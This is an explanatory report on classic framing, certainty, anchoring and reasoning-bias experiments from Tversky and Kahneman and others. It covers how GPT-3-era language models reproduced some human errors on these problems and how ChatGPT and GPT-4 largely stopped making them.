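# Human-like framing and choice biases in GPT-3-era language models, and whether later models lost them

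## The classic experiments and the models that were tested

Cognitive biases are predictable errors of judgment and choice that most people make in the same direction. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman documented many of them in the 1970s and 1980s, using short written problems. In 2022 and 2023, researchers gave the same kinds of problems to large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word. The problems suited these models because they consist entirely of text, and researchers could compare the models' answers with decades of human answers.

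### Framing

The best known of these problems concerns a disease that will kill 600 people unless the government acts. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 students to choose between two programs. Program A saves 200 people for certain. Program B has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most of the students (72%) chose Program A.

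A second group of 155 students read the same story with the options worded differently. Under Program C, 400 people die. Under Program D, there is a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do. Only 22% chose Program C, the sure option.

If 200 of 600 people survive, 400 die, so A and C are the same program. B and D are the same gamble, with the same odds and outcomes. The versions differ only in whether they give the number who live or the number who die, but this moved support for the sure option by 50 percentage points. This is a framing effect, in which people choose differently when the same outcomes are described as gains or as losses. University faculty and physicians showed the reversal too.

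The experiment showed that two similar groups of students split in opposite ways, which they shouldn't have done if the wording made no difference. It couldn't show that any individual was inconsistent, because each student saw only one version. Individual inconsistency is easier to test in a language model, because a researcher can give the same model both versions in separate conversations, with no memory carried between them.

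The two versions may not mean the same thing to readers. David Mandel argued that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 people will die" as "at least 400", according to Data Colada, a blog on behavioural research. If so, the sure option is better in the first version than in the second, and switching is sensible. Experimenters can remove the ambiguity by writing "exactly 200".

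The effect also appears with real diseases. Tversky and Kahneman's 1986 report *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* describes a study in which people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery killed 10 in 100 patients during or soon after the operation and radiation killed none, but surgery gave better odds of being alive after five years. When the outcomes were given as numbers of survivors, 18% of respondents preferred radiation, compared with 44% when the same outcomes were given as numbers of deaths. Experienced physicians and business students with statistical training were no less susceptible to the effect than clinic patients.

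### Expected utility and the certainty effect

To call any of this a mistake one needs a standard, and the usual one is expected utility theory. The slogan in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* is "choose the act with the highest expected utility". Utility is a number for how much a person values an outcome. To score a gamble, one multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

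U = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Expected utility theory allows people to dislike risk. Someone offered either 450 for sure or an even chance of 1,000 or nothing may reasonably take the 450, even though the gamble is worth 500 on average. If their utility is the square root of the money, the sure sum scores about 21.2 and the gamble about 15.8. Any concave utility function, meaning one that rises more slowly as the sums grow, produces risk aversion, and Kahneman and Tversky (1979) note in *Prospect Theory* that the two are equivalent within the theory.

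A framing reversal is another matter. Write u(n) for the utility of n survivors. Someone who prefers Program A to Program B must hold that

u(200) > ⅓u(600) + ⅔u(0)

But C also leaves 200 survivors, and D also leaves either 600 or none, so the same inequality determines the choice between C and D. A cautious person should choose A and C, and a gambler should choose B and D. No utility function makes A better than B and also D better than C.

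The principle at stake is invariance, which holds that different descriptions of the same problem should produce the same preference. In the 1986 report, Tversky and Kahneman ranked four substantive assumptions behind expected utility by how hard they are to give up. Invariance, which all theorists accepted, ranked highest. The lowest was cancellation, the rule that a choice should ignore any circumstance in which both options give the same result, which many theorists had already dropped.

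The certainty effect, which violates cancellation, is a preference for a sure outcome so strong that it conflicts with a person's choices between risky options. Kahneman and Tversky offered 95 people a choice between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain, about a month's income for a typical family, and an 80% chance of 4,000. The sure sum was chosen by 80% of them. When the same people chose between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, 65% chose the larger prize.

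The second pair is the first with every probability cut to a quarter. With u(0) set at zero, choosing the sure 3,000 implies u(3,000) > 0.8u(4,000). Choosing the 20% chance implies 0.2u(4,000) > 0.25u(3,000), or u(3,000) < 0.8u(4,000). The two inequalities can't both hold, so the more than half of respondents who made both choices contradicted the theory.

Choosing the sure 3,000 over an 80% chance of 4,000 is not an error in itself. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023), a study of language models, describes utility theory as requiring the option with the highest expected value, which would make the gamble the only rational choice. That holds only for someone whose utility rises in proportion to money. The mistake doesn't affect the study's measurements, which score a model by how far its choices shift between the two pairs.

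Kahneman and Tversky explained these choices with prospect theory. In the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, become less sensitive as the amounts grow, and weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size. Saving 200 lives therefore feels more than a third as good as saving 600, which favours the sure option, while 400 deaths feel more than two-thirds as bad as 600, which favours the gamble. People also give too much weight to outcomes that are certain, compared with those that are only probable.

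Such habits can cost people money. In another problem from the 1981 paper by Tversky and Kahneman, 150 people chose between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of $1,000, and at the same time between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most took the sure gain, most gambled on the loss, and 73% did both. Together, those two choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two rejected options together give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whether they win or lose. When a different group saw the options already combined, everyone chose the better pair.

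### Problems with a correct answer

In other classic experiments, subjects judge what is true or probable. Anchoring, in which a previously mentioned number pulls an estimate toward it, is one of the simplest biases to produce. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up. The subjects then gave their own estimates. The median estimate was 25% among those who had seen 10 and 45% among those who had seen 65. The subjects could see that the number was arbitrary, and paying them for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

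Jacowitz and Kahneman's *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995) introduced a standard way to measure anchoring. One group estimates a set of quantities with no anchor. The researchers then use the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates as the low and high anchors for other people, which lets them compare the strength of the effect across questions on quite different subjects.

The conjunction fallacy is the error of judging two things more likely to be true together than one of them is alone, which breaks a basic law of probability. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy, and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and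 active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second option, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

The students may have taken "bank teller" to mean "bank teller and not a feminist". To check, the researchers had a new group rate each statement separately on a nine-point scale, which makes that reading less plausible, and 82% still rated the conjunction higher. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% did so on the same scale. But even among doctoral students in decision science, 85% still put the two statements in the wrong order when they appeared in a list of eight.

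Shane Frederick's cognitive reflection test (CRT), published in 2005, has three items, each with a tempting wrong answer.

- A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. What does the ball cost? Most people think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The ball costs 5 cents.
- Five machines make five widgets in five minutes. How long do 100 machines need for 100 widgets? The tempting answer is 100 minutes. Each machine takes five minutes over one widget, so the correct answer is five.
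- A patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake on day 48. When did it cover half the lake? The tempting answer is day 24, and the correct one is day 47, one doubling earlier.

An item's intuitive answer is the specific wrong answer that people are tempted to give, such as 10 cents. Any other wrong answer, such as 30 cents, is atypical. The distinction matters for language models because a weak model can fail an item without making the human mistake.

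Researchers have also used semantic illusions, which are questions with a false assumption that is easy to miss. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, people tend to say two, even though they know the Ark was Noah's. These questions need no arithmetic, so they help researchers distinguish errors caused by a misleading question from errors in calculation.

### Beliefs, preferences and two kinds of thinking

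Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, sort such experiments by the standard that applies to them. Belief-based tasks test judgments about what is true or probable, and the standard for revising those judgments is Bayes' law, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence. Preference-based tasks test choices, and the standard is expected utility. Linda and anchoring are belief-based tasks. The CRT and semantic illusions also fit there, since each has a correct answer even where Bayes' law plays no part. Framing and the certainty effect are preference-based.

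Belief-based and preference-based tasks are scored differently. The answer "ten cents" is wrong by itself, whereas choosing Program A shows a framing bias only when the same chooser also picks Program D. A model can therefore improve on belief-based tasks by learning correct answers one at a time, but on preference-based tasks it has to make its choices fit together. This report calls preferences coherent when the choices fit together as if made from one stable ranking of outcomes.

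Psychologists often explain human errors by distinguishing system 1 thinking, which is fast, automatic and reliant on mental shortcuts, from system 2 thinking, which is slow, deliberate and effortful. On this account, people get the bat and ball problem wrong because "10 cents" comes to mind at once through system 1 and they don't use system 2 to check it. The account explains framing less well, because a person can think hard about 400 deaths and still find them unbearable. Statistical training helped with the Linda problem when the comparison was plain, but it did not reduce the framing effect among business students in the lung cancer problem.

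Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, applied the distinction to machines. A language model produces each word in a single pass through its network, which resembles system 1. But before each new word, it also processes the question and everything it has written so far. If it writes out intermediate steps before the final answer (chain-of-thought reasoning), the text serves as a notepad and the whole process begins to resemble system 2. Hagendorff and colleagues compare only behaviour, and stress that they don't equate the model's workings with human thought.

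### The models

Most of the early experiments used models from one company, OpenAI, and the order in which these appeared matters for everything that follows.

| Model | Release | Training |
|---|---|---|
| davinci (base GPT-3) | 2020 | Predicting text, nothing more |
| text-davinci-002 | 2022 | Instruction tuning |
| text-davinci-003 | November 2022 | Instruction tuning and human feedback |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | November 2022 | The same methods, aimed at conversation |
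| GPT-4 | March 2023 | A newer model, also tuned with human feedback |

A base model has learned only to predict text, so it won't necessarily answer a question. Itzhak and colleagues found that base models tended to reply with more questions, so they instead compared the probabilities the models assigned to each possible answer. Instruction tuning is further training on examples of instructions and good responses, which makes a model follow instructions much more reliably. Training on human feedback is a further step in which people compare or rate the model's responses, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind people preferred.

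Papers do not label these models consistently. Hagendorff and colleagues list text-davinci-003 as a GPT-3 model, while Itzhak and colleagues count it as GPT-3.5. A paper that reports a human-like bias in "GPT-3" may therefore describe either the base model or one that OpenAI had tuned on instructions, and this difference matters if tuning itself affects the biases. Outsiders cannot compare the base and tuned versions of GPT-4, because OpenAI never released the base version.

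Temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters into the choice of each word, also affects how to read the results. At zero, the model always picks the most probable word, so repeating a question gives much the same answer each time. At higher settings the answers vary, and a researcher can count them much like answers from different people. "The model chose A 70% of the time" can therefore mean 70% of repeated runs of one question or 70% of many differently worded questions.

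GPT-3 models often made the same mistakes people make. Hagendorff and colleagues reported that these mistakes had largely disappeared in ChatGPT and GPT-4 on their tests. The newer models may reason better, partly because they write out their steps. They may also have been trained on the questions or close copies of them. Itzhak and colleagues' results suggest a third possibility, that tuning changed the biases and in some cases strengthened or even created them.

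## What the first tests found in GPT-3

### The cognitive reflection test

Nye, Tessler and colleagues (2021) ran one of the earliest bat-and-ball tests on GPT-3. In *Improving Coherence and Consistency in Neural Sequence Models with Dual-System, Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, they argued that language models resemble system 1 with no system 2 to check it, a weakness they hoped to repair. To illustrate it, they gave all three items of the cognitive reflection test to davinci, the base version of GPT-3, at temperature zero. The model answered that the ball costs 10 cents, as most people do.

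Nye and colleagues did not know whether the test was in GPT-3's training data, so they also tried other total prices, keeping the bat a dollar more expensive than the ball.

| Total price | Correct answer | GPT-3's answer |
|---|---|---|
| $1.10 | 5 cents | 10 cents |
| $1.20 | 10 cents | 20 cents |
| $1.30 | 15 cents | 30 cents |
| $1.70 | 35 cents | 70 cents |

Every answer is the total minus one dollar, the shortcut people are tempted to take. A model that had only memorised "10 cents" would not have produced 70 cents, so the error looks general. The lily pad problem gave a similar result. The model halved 48 days to get 24, and it also halved 20, 24 and 100 days, but it returned nothing for four other numbers.

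The widget problem gave a different result. Davinci correctly answered five minutes to the original question. When Nye and colleagues replaced the fives with sixes, it answered six minutes, and it stayed correct up to 10. At 11, 12 and 13, it switched to the tempting answer, 100 minutes. All of these answers, right or wrong, repeat a number from the question. The puzzle works the same way at 10 and 11, so a model that had worked out the first answers should have worked out the later ones too.

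Nye and colleagues proposed fixing this by having a second program do the checking. GPT-3 translated each sentence of a short story into a simple command, such as one that moves Mary to the office, and an ordinary program kept track of where everyone and everything was. On 200 questions about where an object had ended up, GPT-3 alone got 29% right and the combination got them all right. GPT-3 could evidently read individual sentences, but it was poor at keeping the facts consistent.

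### The disease problem

In *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, Jones and Steinhardt (2022) tested GPT-3 on 704 versions of Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. They used eight population sizes, from 60 to 6,000, and eleven probabilities, from one-sixth to five-sixths, that the gamble would save everyone. The sure option always saved the matching fraction of the population, so the two options had the same expected number of survivors. Each combination appeared in both the "saved" and "die" wordings.

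Two design choices make the result easier to trust. Language models can favour an option merely because it comes first or has the label A, so Jones and Steinhardt tried the gamble in both positions and under both labels. They also put "exactly" before the number of people saved or killed, which removes the ambiguity that Mandel pointed out. Each prompt ended with "Answer: Option", so the model had to supply a letter without first writing out any reasoning.

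The table gives the percentage of prompts on which GPT-3 took the gamble, with Tversky and Kahneman's students for comparison.

| Chance that the gamble saves everyone | "Saved" wording | "Die" wording | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, below one half | 11.3% | 60.0% | 48.7 |
| GPT-3, one half | 21.9% | 46.9% | 25.0 |
| GPT-3, above one half | 84.4% | 93.8% | 9.4 |
| GPT-3, all versions | 45.4% | 74.1% | 28.7 |
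| Students, one third | 28% | 78% | 50 |

When the gamble was unlikely to succeed, GPT-3's choices changed with the wording almost as much as the students' did. The figures of 11.3% and 60.0% are averages over five probabilities (one-sixth, one-fifth, one-quarter, one-third and two-fifths), so they cover cases close to the original one-third problem as well as that problem itself.

The resemblance to people fades as the gamble becomes more likely to succeed. When the chance of success was above one half, GPT-3 usually took the gamble under either wording. Jones and Steinhardt suggest that people might do the same, since a gamble with an 80% chance of saving everyone feels less risky. But prospect theory predicts that people would still prefer the sure option in the "saved" wording, just as most of Kahneman and Tversky's respondents preferred a sure 3,000 pounds to an 80% chance of 4,000.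 So GPT-3 probably differed from people here, though nobody had tested people on the disease problem at those probabilities.

This is still the best early evidence of a framing effect in GPT-3, because it rests on hundreds of prompts and their wording leaves few other plausible explanations. Jones and Steinhardt call the model "davinci-002", but given the date, they presumably mean text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had tuned on instructions. The result is therefore probably weak evidence about the base model.

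Most of their paper concerns Codex, a relative of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to write computer code. They used human biases to guess how it might fail. For their version of framing, they put an irrelevant function before each programming problem. The function ended in a line such as one that prints "Hello world!". On 164 problems, Codex's accuracy fell from 32.9% to between 2.4% and 10.6%, depending on the line, and on average it copied the line into its answer 81% of the time. In another test, they asked for code to delete only the files that used every package on a list. When the list had three or more packages, Codex wrote code that deleted the wrong files on at least 80% of prompts.

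The coding tests show how easily text just before a question could end up in the answer, which is a reason for caution about anchoring. They don't involve gains or losses, so they are not evidence of a framing effect in this report's sense.

### Anchoring

Jones and Steinhardt also adapted Jacowitz and Kahneman's anchoring study, using 14 of its 15 questions. The original study took its anchors from other people's guesses, but Jones and Steinhardt set theirs 20% or 50% above and below the true answers. For example, the Mississippi is about 2,350 miles long, so the 50% anchors were 1,175 and 3,525 miles. The model first read a statement that the river is longer than the low anchor or shorter than the high one, then a question asking for its length. The researchers compared the model's estimate with the one it gave without an anchor.

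With two anchors per question at each distance, this comes to 56 prompts. GPT-3's estimate moved toward the anchor on 20 of them, moved away on 6 and stayed the same on 7. On the other 23 the output was gibberish. The estimate moved toward the anchor more often when the anchor was 50% from the true value (43% of prompts) than when it was 20% away (29%).

GPT-3's estimates shifted in the same direction as people's do, but the evidence is weak. When GPT-3 changed its estimate, the new figure matched the anchor exactly 67% of the time, so it may have just been copying. The anchors were also informative, unlike a number from a wheel of fortune. GPT-3 read a true statement about the river, and it is reasonable to revise an estimate after learning a fact. Some anchors were odd because they were calculated as percentages. The high anchor for the year the telephone was invented, for example, was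 2814. The model, "davinci-001", was also an earlier one than the model used for the disease problem.

Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (2023), in *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*, got the opposite result with text-davinci-003. They reasoned that anchoring affects people only when they are unsure of the answer, and that GPT-3 has memorised the answers to most of the classic questions. They therefore chose a quantity it could not have memorised, the length of a random string of 40 to 60 symbols such as exclamation marks and percent signs. The model could estimate this length but not count it exactly.

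The task was a piece of unfinished computer code. In the simplest version, one line set a variable to the anchor, and the next required the length of the string. Small anchors were between 10 and 29, and large ones between 71 and 90. A second version used two anchors. In the remaining versions, the anchor was the stated length of one or two other strings, which made it more relevant to the task. Shaki and colleagues ran 840 queries for each version.

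| What came before the string | Mean estimate, small anchor | Mean estimate, large anchor |
|---|---|---|
| One number | 41.5 | 41.3 |
| Two numbers | 41.1 | 39.9 |
| One other string and its length | 45.8 | 42.0 |
| Two other strings and their lengths | 48.9 | 46.3 |

The right-hand column is smaller in every row, whereas anchoring would make it larger. The difference in the first row is not statistically significant. The others are, although Shaki and colleagues consider the second too small to matter and describe only the last two as a reversal. They conclude that GPT-3 had no anchoring effect, and mention that they could not replicate Jones and Steinhardt's finding.

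The two experiments differ too much for one to refute the other. Jones and Steinhardt's prompt connected the anchor to the quantity in question, as experiments on people do by asking whether the true figure is higher or lower. Shaki and colleagues left that step out. A number assigned to an unrelated variable in a piece of code has little bearing on the question, and people might ignore it too. The experiments also used different model versions. *Humanlike Cognitive Patterns as Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*, a review by Tang and Kejriwal (2024), lists another positive result from Suri and colleagues, who reported anchoring in GPT-3.5. Anchoring in these models seems to have depended on how the prompt introduced the anchor.

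Shaki and colleagues did find other human patterns in the same model. People take longer to compare two numbers that are close together, and text-davinci-003 was less confident in its answer when the numbers were close. It also linked small numbers with "left" and large ones with "right", as people tend to do. The researchers doubt that it learned these patterns by imitation, since it is hard to see how ordinary text would reflect reaction times measured in a laboratory.

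### Twelve short problems

In the broadest of the early studies, *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) treated the model as a participant in a series of psychology experiments. They first gave it 12 vignettes, short written scenarios ending in a question, and recorded one answer to each at temperature zero. GPT-3 answered six correctly, and Binz and Schulz judged all 12 answers human-like.

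The six wrong answers make the best case that GPT-3 erred as people do. It said that Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, and passed over a third option, that she belonged to the National Rifle Association, which the researchers had added to catch atypical answers. It gave the intuitive answer to all three items of the cognitive reflection test. The remaining two errors came from less familiar problems:

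- One hospital has about 45 births a day and another about 15. Which records more days on which over 60% of the babies are boys? The smaller one does, because small samples stray further from the average. GPT-3 answered that they would be about the same, which is also what people tend to think.
- A patient has either a common disease (80% likely) or a rare one (20%). One test comes out positive for 90% of patients with the common disease and 20% of the others. A second test comes out positive for 90% of patients with the rare disease and 10% of the others. The second test separates the diseases better, but GPT-3 chose the first, as people tend to.

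All six errors were ones people typically make. The model could have answered the cognitive reflection test questions with any number, so it is unlikely to have given 10 cents, 100 minutes and 24 days by chance.

The figure of 12 out of 12 is less impressive than it sounds. Binz and Schulz counted an answer as human-like if it was either correct or a common human mistake, so a flawless reasoner would also have scored 12. On two of the vignettes GPT-3 was right where most people are wrong. In one of these, 85% of a city's cabs are green and 15% blue, and a witness who is right 80% of the time says that the cab in an accident was blue. By Bayes' law, the probability that it was blue is

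(0.15 × 0.80) / (0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20) ≈ 0.41

In the cab problem, people tend to neglect how few of the cabs are blue, but GPT-3 gave an approximately correct answer of 0.4. It also solved Wason's card problem. In that problem, one must decide which of four cards (A, K, 4 and 7) to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people choose A and 4, but the correct answer is A and 7.

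Binz and Schulz's GPT-3 wrongly answered 100 minutes to the widget question. They write that earlier work had found the same for the whole test, citing Nye and colleagues, but davinci had answered the widget question correctly there. The prompts were slightly different, and the models may have been too. In the journal version, Binz and Schulz (2023) identify their model only as "Davinci", the largest of four GPT-3 models then available, and don't give the exact version. Its answers were in complete sentences, which is consistent with a tuned model but doesn't prove it was one. The exact version matters because Itzhak and colleagues found that tuning can change the certainty effect.

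The vignettes are also famous. In the Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence from a psychologist's point of view*, Binz said GPT-3 may have already encountered the Linda problem and the answer people usually give. Small changes to the vignettes caused GPT-3 to make mistakes that people do not make.

GPT-3 matched people less closely when tested on a wider range of experiments. In *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) used text-davinci-003 to repeat 14 studies from Many Labs 2, a large project that had re-run well-known psychology experiments on people. They fixed their analysis in advance. The model reproduced the original finding in three of the eight studies they could analyse. In the remaining six of the 14, its answers varied too little to compare the experimental conditions. Park and colleagues call this the "correct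 answer" effect, because the model behaved as if even questions of opinion had one right answer. Results on the classic reasoning problems may therefore overstate how human GPT-3 was in general.

### Choices between gambles

Binz and Schulz wanted problems that could not have been in GPT-3's training data, so they used a recent collection of more than 13,000 choices between two gambles. They scored each choice by its regret, the expected value of the better option minus that of the option chosen. Only the largest model, Davinci, did better than chance, and people did better than Davinci. When they varied the wording on 2,500 of the gambles, ten of twelve variants again gave results better than chance and worse than people. Regret measures departures from expected value, so a chooser who dislikes risk will score some regret even if their choices are consistent.

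To look for inconsistency, Binz and Schulz went back to the pairs of problems that Kahneman and Tversky had used in 1979. These gambles were not new. Apart from the change from pounds to dollars, they are nearly the same as the ones in a very famous paper. The researchers set the temperature to one and recorded the probability that the model would choose a given option, averaged over both orders of presentation. From these probabilities they tested for six biases and found three:

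- a framing effect
- a certainty effect
- an overweighting bias, in which the difference between a 1% and a 2% chance matters more than the difference between 41% and 42%

The framing pair shows how the method works. In one problem, the model has received $1,000 and must choose between a sure gain of $500 and an even chance of gaining $1,000 or nothing. In the other, it has received $2,000 and must choose between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. In both problems, the sure option leaves it with $1,500, and the gamble leaves it with $1,000 or $2,000. GPT-3 chose the gamble with probability 0.515 when the options were framed as gains and 0.617 when they were framed as losses.

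Binz and Schulz compared such probabilities by their log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p):

- gains: ln(0.515 / 0.485) ≈ 0.06
- losses: ln(0.617 / 0.383) ≈ 0.47

The difference is about 0.41 in log-odds, and it is positive, so the loss wording made the gamble more attractive, as it does for people. The effect is much smaller than in people, though. In Kahneman and Tversky's original experiment, 16% took the gamble when it was worded as a gain and 69% when it was worded as a loss, a difference of about 2.5 in log-odds. GPT-3 also slightly favoured the gamble in both versions, so the wording didn't change which option it favoured.

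The certainty effect is less clear, because the pairs of problems that test for it gave conflicting results. In one pair, the first problem offers a sure $2,400 or a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. The second problem removes a 66% chance of $2,400 from both options, leaving a 34% chance of $2,400 or a 33% chance of $2,500. GPT-3 chose the option with the $2,500 prize with probability 0.205 when the alternative was certain and 0.386 when it was not. This is a log-odds increase of 0.89, in the same direction as the shift in people's choices.

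In the other pair, GPT-3 chose an 80% chance of $4,000 over a sure $3,000 with probability 0.280. If the model had been drawn to certainty, that probability should have risen when both chances were cut to a quarter of their original values. It fell to 0.223, a change of −0.30 in log-odds. The model therefore favoured the safer option both times, a pattern that expected utility theory allows but most people don't show.

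Binz and Schulz's 2022 version numbers 13 such comparisons but doesn't name the bias each one tests. The comparisons appear to follow the order in which the journal version lists the biases. If so, a third pair, which turns the 3,000 and 4,000 into losses, also tests the certainty effect. The table compares GPT-3's results on these pairs, and on a pair about the order of events, with those of Kahneman and Tversky's respondents. The probabilities are for choosing the riskier option, and a change is positive if it goes in the same direction as people's.

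| Pair of problems | GPT-3, first and second problem | Change in log-odds | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing: gains, then losses | 0.52, 0.62 | +0.41 | 16%, 69% |
| Certainty: $2,400 sure, then uncertain | 0.20, 0.39 | +0.89 | 18%, 83% |
| Certainty: $3,000 sure, then uncertain | 0.28, 0.22 | −0.30 | 20%, 65% |
| Certainty: loss of $3,000 sure, then uncertain | 0.69, 0.38 | +1.30 | 92%, 42% |
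| Same chances in one stage, then in two | 0.22, 0.67 | −1.94 | 65%, 22% |

The option most people preferred changed in every row, but GPT-3's changed only in the last two. The pair with losses is the stronger evidence for a certainty effect, because the model preferred to gamble when the alternative was a certain loss but chose the safer option when neither loss was certain. No utility function is consistent with both choices. But each probability comes from one wording of one problem. Binz and Schulz tested other wordings for the large set of gambles but not for these pairs, so we cannot tell how much an irrelevant change of phrasing would have changed the probabilities.

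The same disagreement appears with the reflection effect, which is people's tendency to avoid risk with gains and seek it with losses. (The journal version defines it the wrong way round.) Binz and Schulz report that GPT-3 did not show this effect. Yet when the amounts were 3,000 and 4,000, it chose the gamble with probability 0.28 for gains and 0.69 for losses, which matches the human pattern. When the chances were very small, people's preferences tend to reverse. They prefer a one-in-a-thousand chance of $5,000 to a sure $5, and would rather lose a sure $5 than run the same risk of losing $5,000, which is why they buy both lottery tickets and insurance. GPT-3 did the opposite, choosing the chance of winning $5,000 with probability 0.10 and the risk of losing $5,000 with probability 0.83.

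The last row of the table covers the isolation effect, another bias that Binz and Schulz did not find. The prompt describes a game with a 25% chance of reaching a second stage, which offers either $3,000 for sure or an 80% chance of $4,000. GPT-3 must choose between them before the game starts. The overall chances are 25% for $3,000 and 20% for $4,000, the same as in the simple version of the problem. People tend to ignore the first stage and take the "sure" $3,000. GPT-3 did the opposite, and its probability of choosing the $4,000 gamble rose from 0.22 in the simple version to 0.67 in the two-stage version. This counts as the absence of a human bias, but it is the largest inconsistency in the table, and it violates invariance just as a framing effect does.

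## The report that the errors disappeared in ChatGPT and GPT-4

Most of the early studies asked one version of GPT-3 a few famous questions, so they couldn't show whether errors became more or less common as models improved. Hagendorff and colleagues gave 200 newly written questions to ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to GPT-4. The human-like errors became more common as the models grew, then mostly vanished. They wrote that the "strong tendency to respond intuitively stops abruptly with the arrival of ChatGPT", and that the newer models were "decisively outperforming humans in their ability to avoid traps".

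### The questions and the scoring

The set contained 50 tasks modelled on each of the three items of the cognitive reflection test, and 50 semantic illusions. These are typical:

- **Bat and ball:** A potato and a camera together cost $1.40, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. What does the camera cost? The correct answer is 20 cents and the intuitive one is 40.
- **Widgets:** How long do 4 people need to tailor 4 jackets, if 7 people tailor 7 jackets in 7 hours? The correct answer is seven hours and the intuitive one is four.
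- **Doubling:** A colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days. When is the cave half full? The correct answer is day 59 and the intuitive one is day 30.
- **Semantic illusion:** Which artist designed the Sagrada Família, the famous church in Madrid? The intuitive answer is Antoni Gaudí, but the church is in Barcelona.

Freelance assistants who did not know the hypothesis wrote the doubling tasks and the illusions, and the researchers generated the rest automatically. The researchers wanted new questions because the models had probably read the original three items along with their solutions. Even with new wording, a model could have seen many similar puzzles, as Hagendorff and colleagues acknowledge.

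The researchers sorted every answer by hand as correct, intuitive or atypical. The illusions needed an extra check, because someone who doesn't know where the Sagrada Família is can't notice the mistake in the question. Whenever a model gave the intuitive answer, they reset it and asked directly about the fact it had missed, such as where the church is. If the model got that wrong, they reclassified its original answer as atypical. The intuitive category therefore contains only errors that the model had the knowledge to avoid.

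For comparison, 500 people recruited online in June 2023 each answered four questions, one of each kind. The researchers dropped 45 who admitted using a language model or other outside help. The remaining 455 got 38% of the CRT tasks right, close to the 41% in Frederick's original study, so the new tasks seem to have been about as hard as the old ones.

### Three stages

The table shows results for people and for seven of the ten models. Babbage and curie are smaller versions of GPT-3. Some figures come from a more detailed breakdown in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022), a preprint of the same study, revised in August 2023.

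| | CRT, correct | CRT, intuitive | Illusions, correct | Illusions, intuitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 babbage | 15% | under 5% | 2% | 46% |
| GPT-3 curie | 15% | 21% | 4% | 70% |
| text-davinci-001 | 3% | 70% | 6% | 80% |
| text-davinci-002 | 3% | 87% | 8% | 78% |
| text-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 18% | 72% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 59% | 15% | 74% | 24% |
| GPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 88% | 10% |
| People | 38% | 55% | 26% | 64% |

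On the CRT tasks, the small models mostly gave atypical answers. GPT-1's answer to the question about bats was "a lot", and babbage's was about ten days. Babbage and curie each got 15% right, though all but one of their correct answers were to widget tasks, which a model can solve by repeating the most frequent number. Such copying probably also explains why davinci solved the original widget problem when Nye and colleagues tested it.

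The large davinci models understood the questions better and fell for the traps more often than people did. They could do the arithmetic, since a model has to halve 60 to get the wrong answer about the bats. *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023), an earlier version of the study, also reports that text-davinci-003 solved 95% of such tasks once they were reworded to remove the trap.

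Intuitive answers became common at a smaller model size for the illusions than for the CRT. Curie gave the intuitive answer to 70% of the illusions but only 21% of the CRT tasks. This makes sense, because a model needs only some general knowledge to be misled by an illusion, but it has to do a calculation to reach the intuitive answer to a CRT task.

The later models, ChatGPT and GPT-4, answered most of the CRT tasks and most of the illusions correctly. The improvement is far too large to be chance, and it appears in questions that have little in common except a tempting wrong answer. This is the best evidence that the errors disappeared, although some remained. GPT-4 gave no intuitive answers on the CRT tasks, but it still gave the tempting wrong answer to one illusion in ten, and ChatGPT did so for about one in four.

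The obvious answer was wrong on every question in the set, so a model that always avoided obvious answers would also have scored well. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) tests for this in a newer system, Jev. Given four options per question, Jev chose the correct answer on 99% of the 150 CRT tasks. It also got 96% right on control versions in which the obvious answer is correct, so it wasn't just avoiding obvious answers. The original study did not run this control on GPT-4, and by 2026 the questions had been public for three years, so Jev may have seen them in training.

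It is also debatable whether falling for an illusion is always a failure. A person who asks about the church in Madrid probably wants to hear "Gaudí", and people often let such slips pass to keep a conversation moving. Hagendorff and colleagues raise this point but weigh it against the harm that language models do when they repeat false information, which is a good reason to prefer a model that corrects the question.

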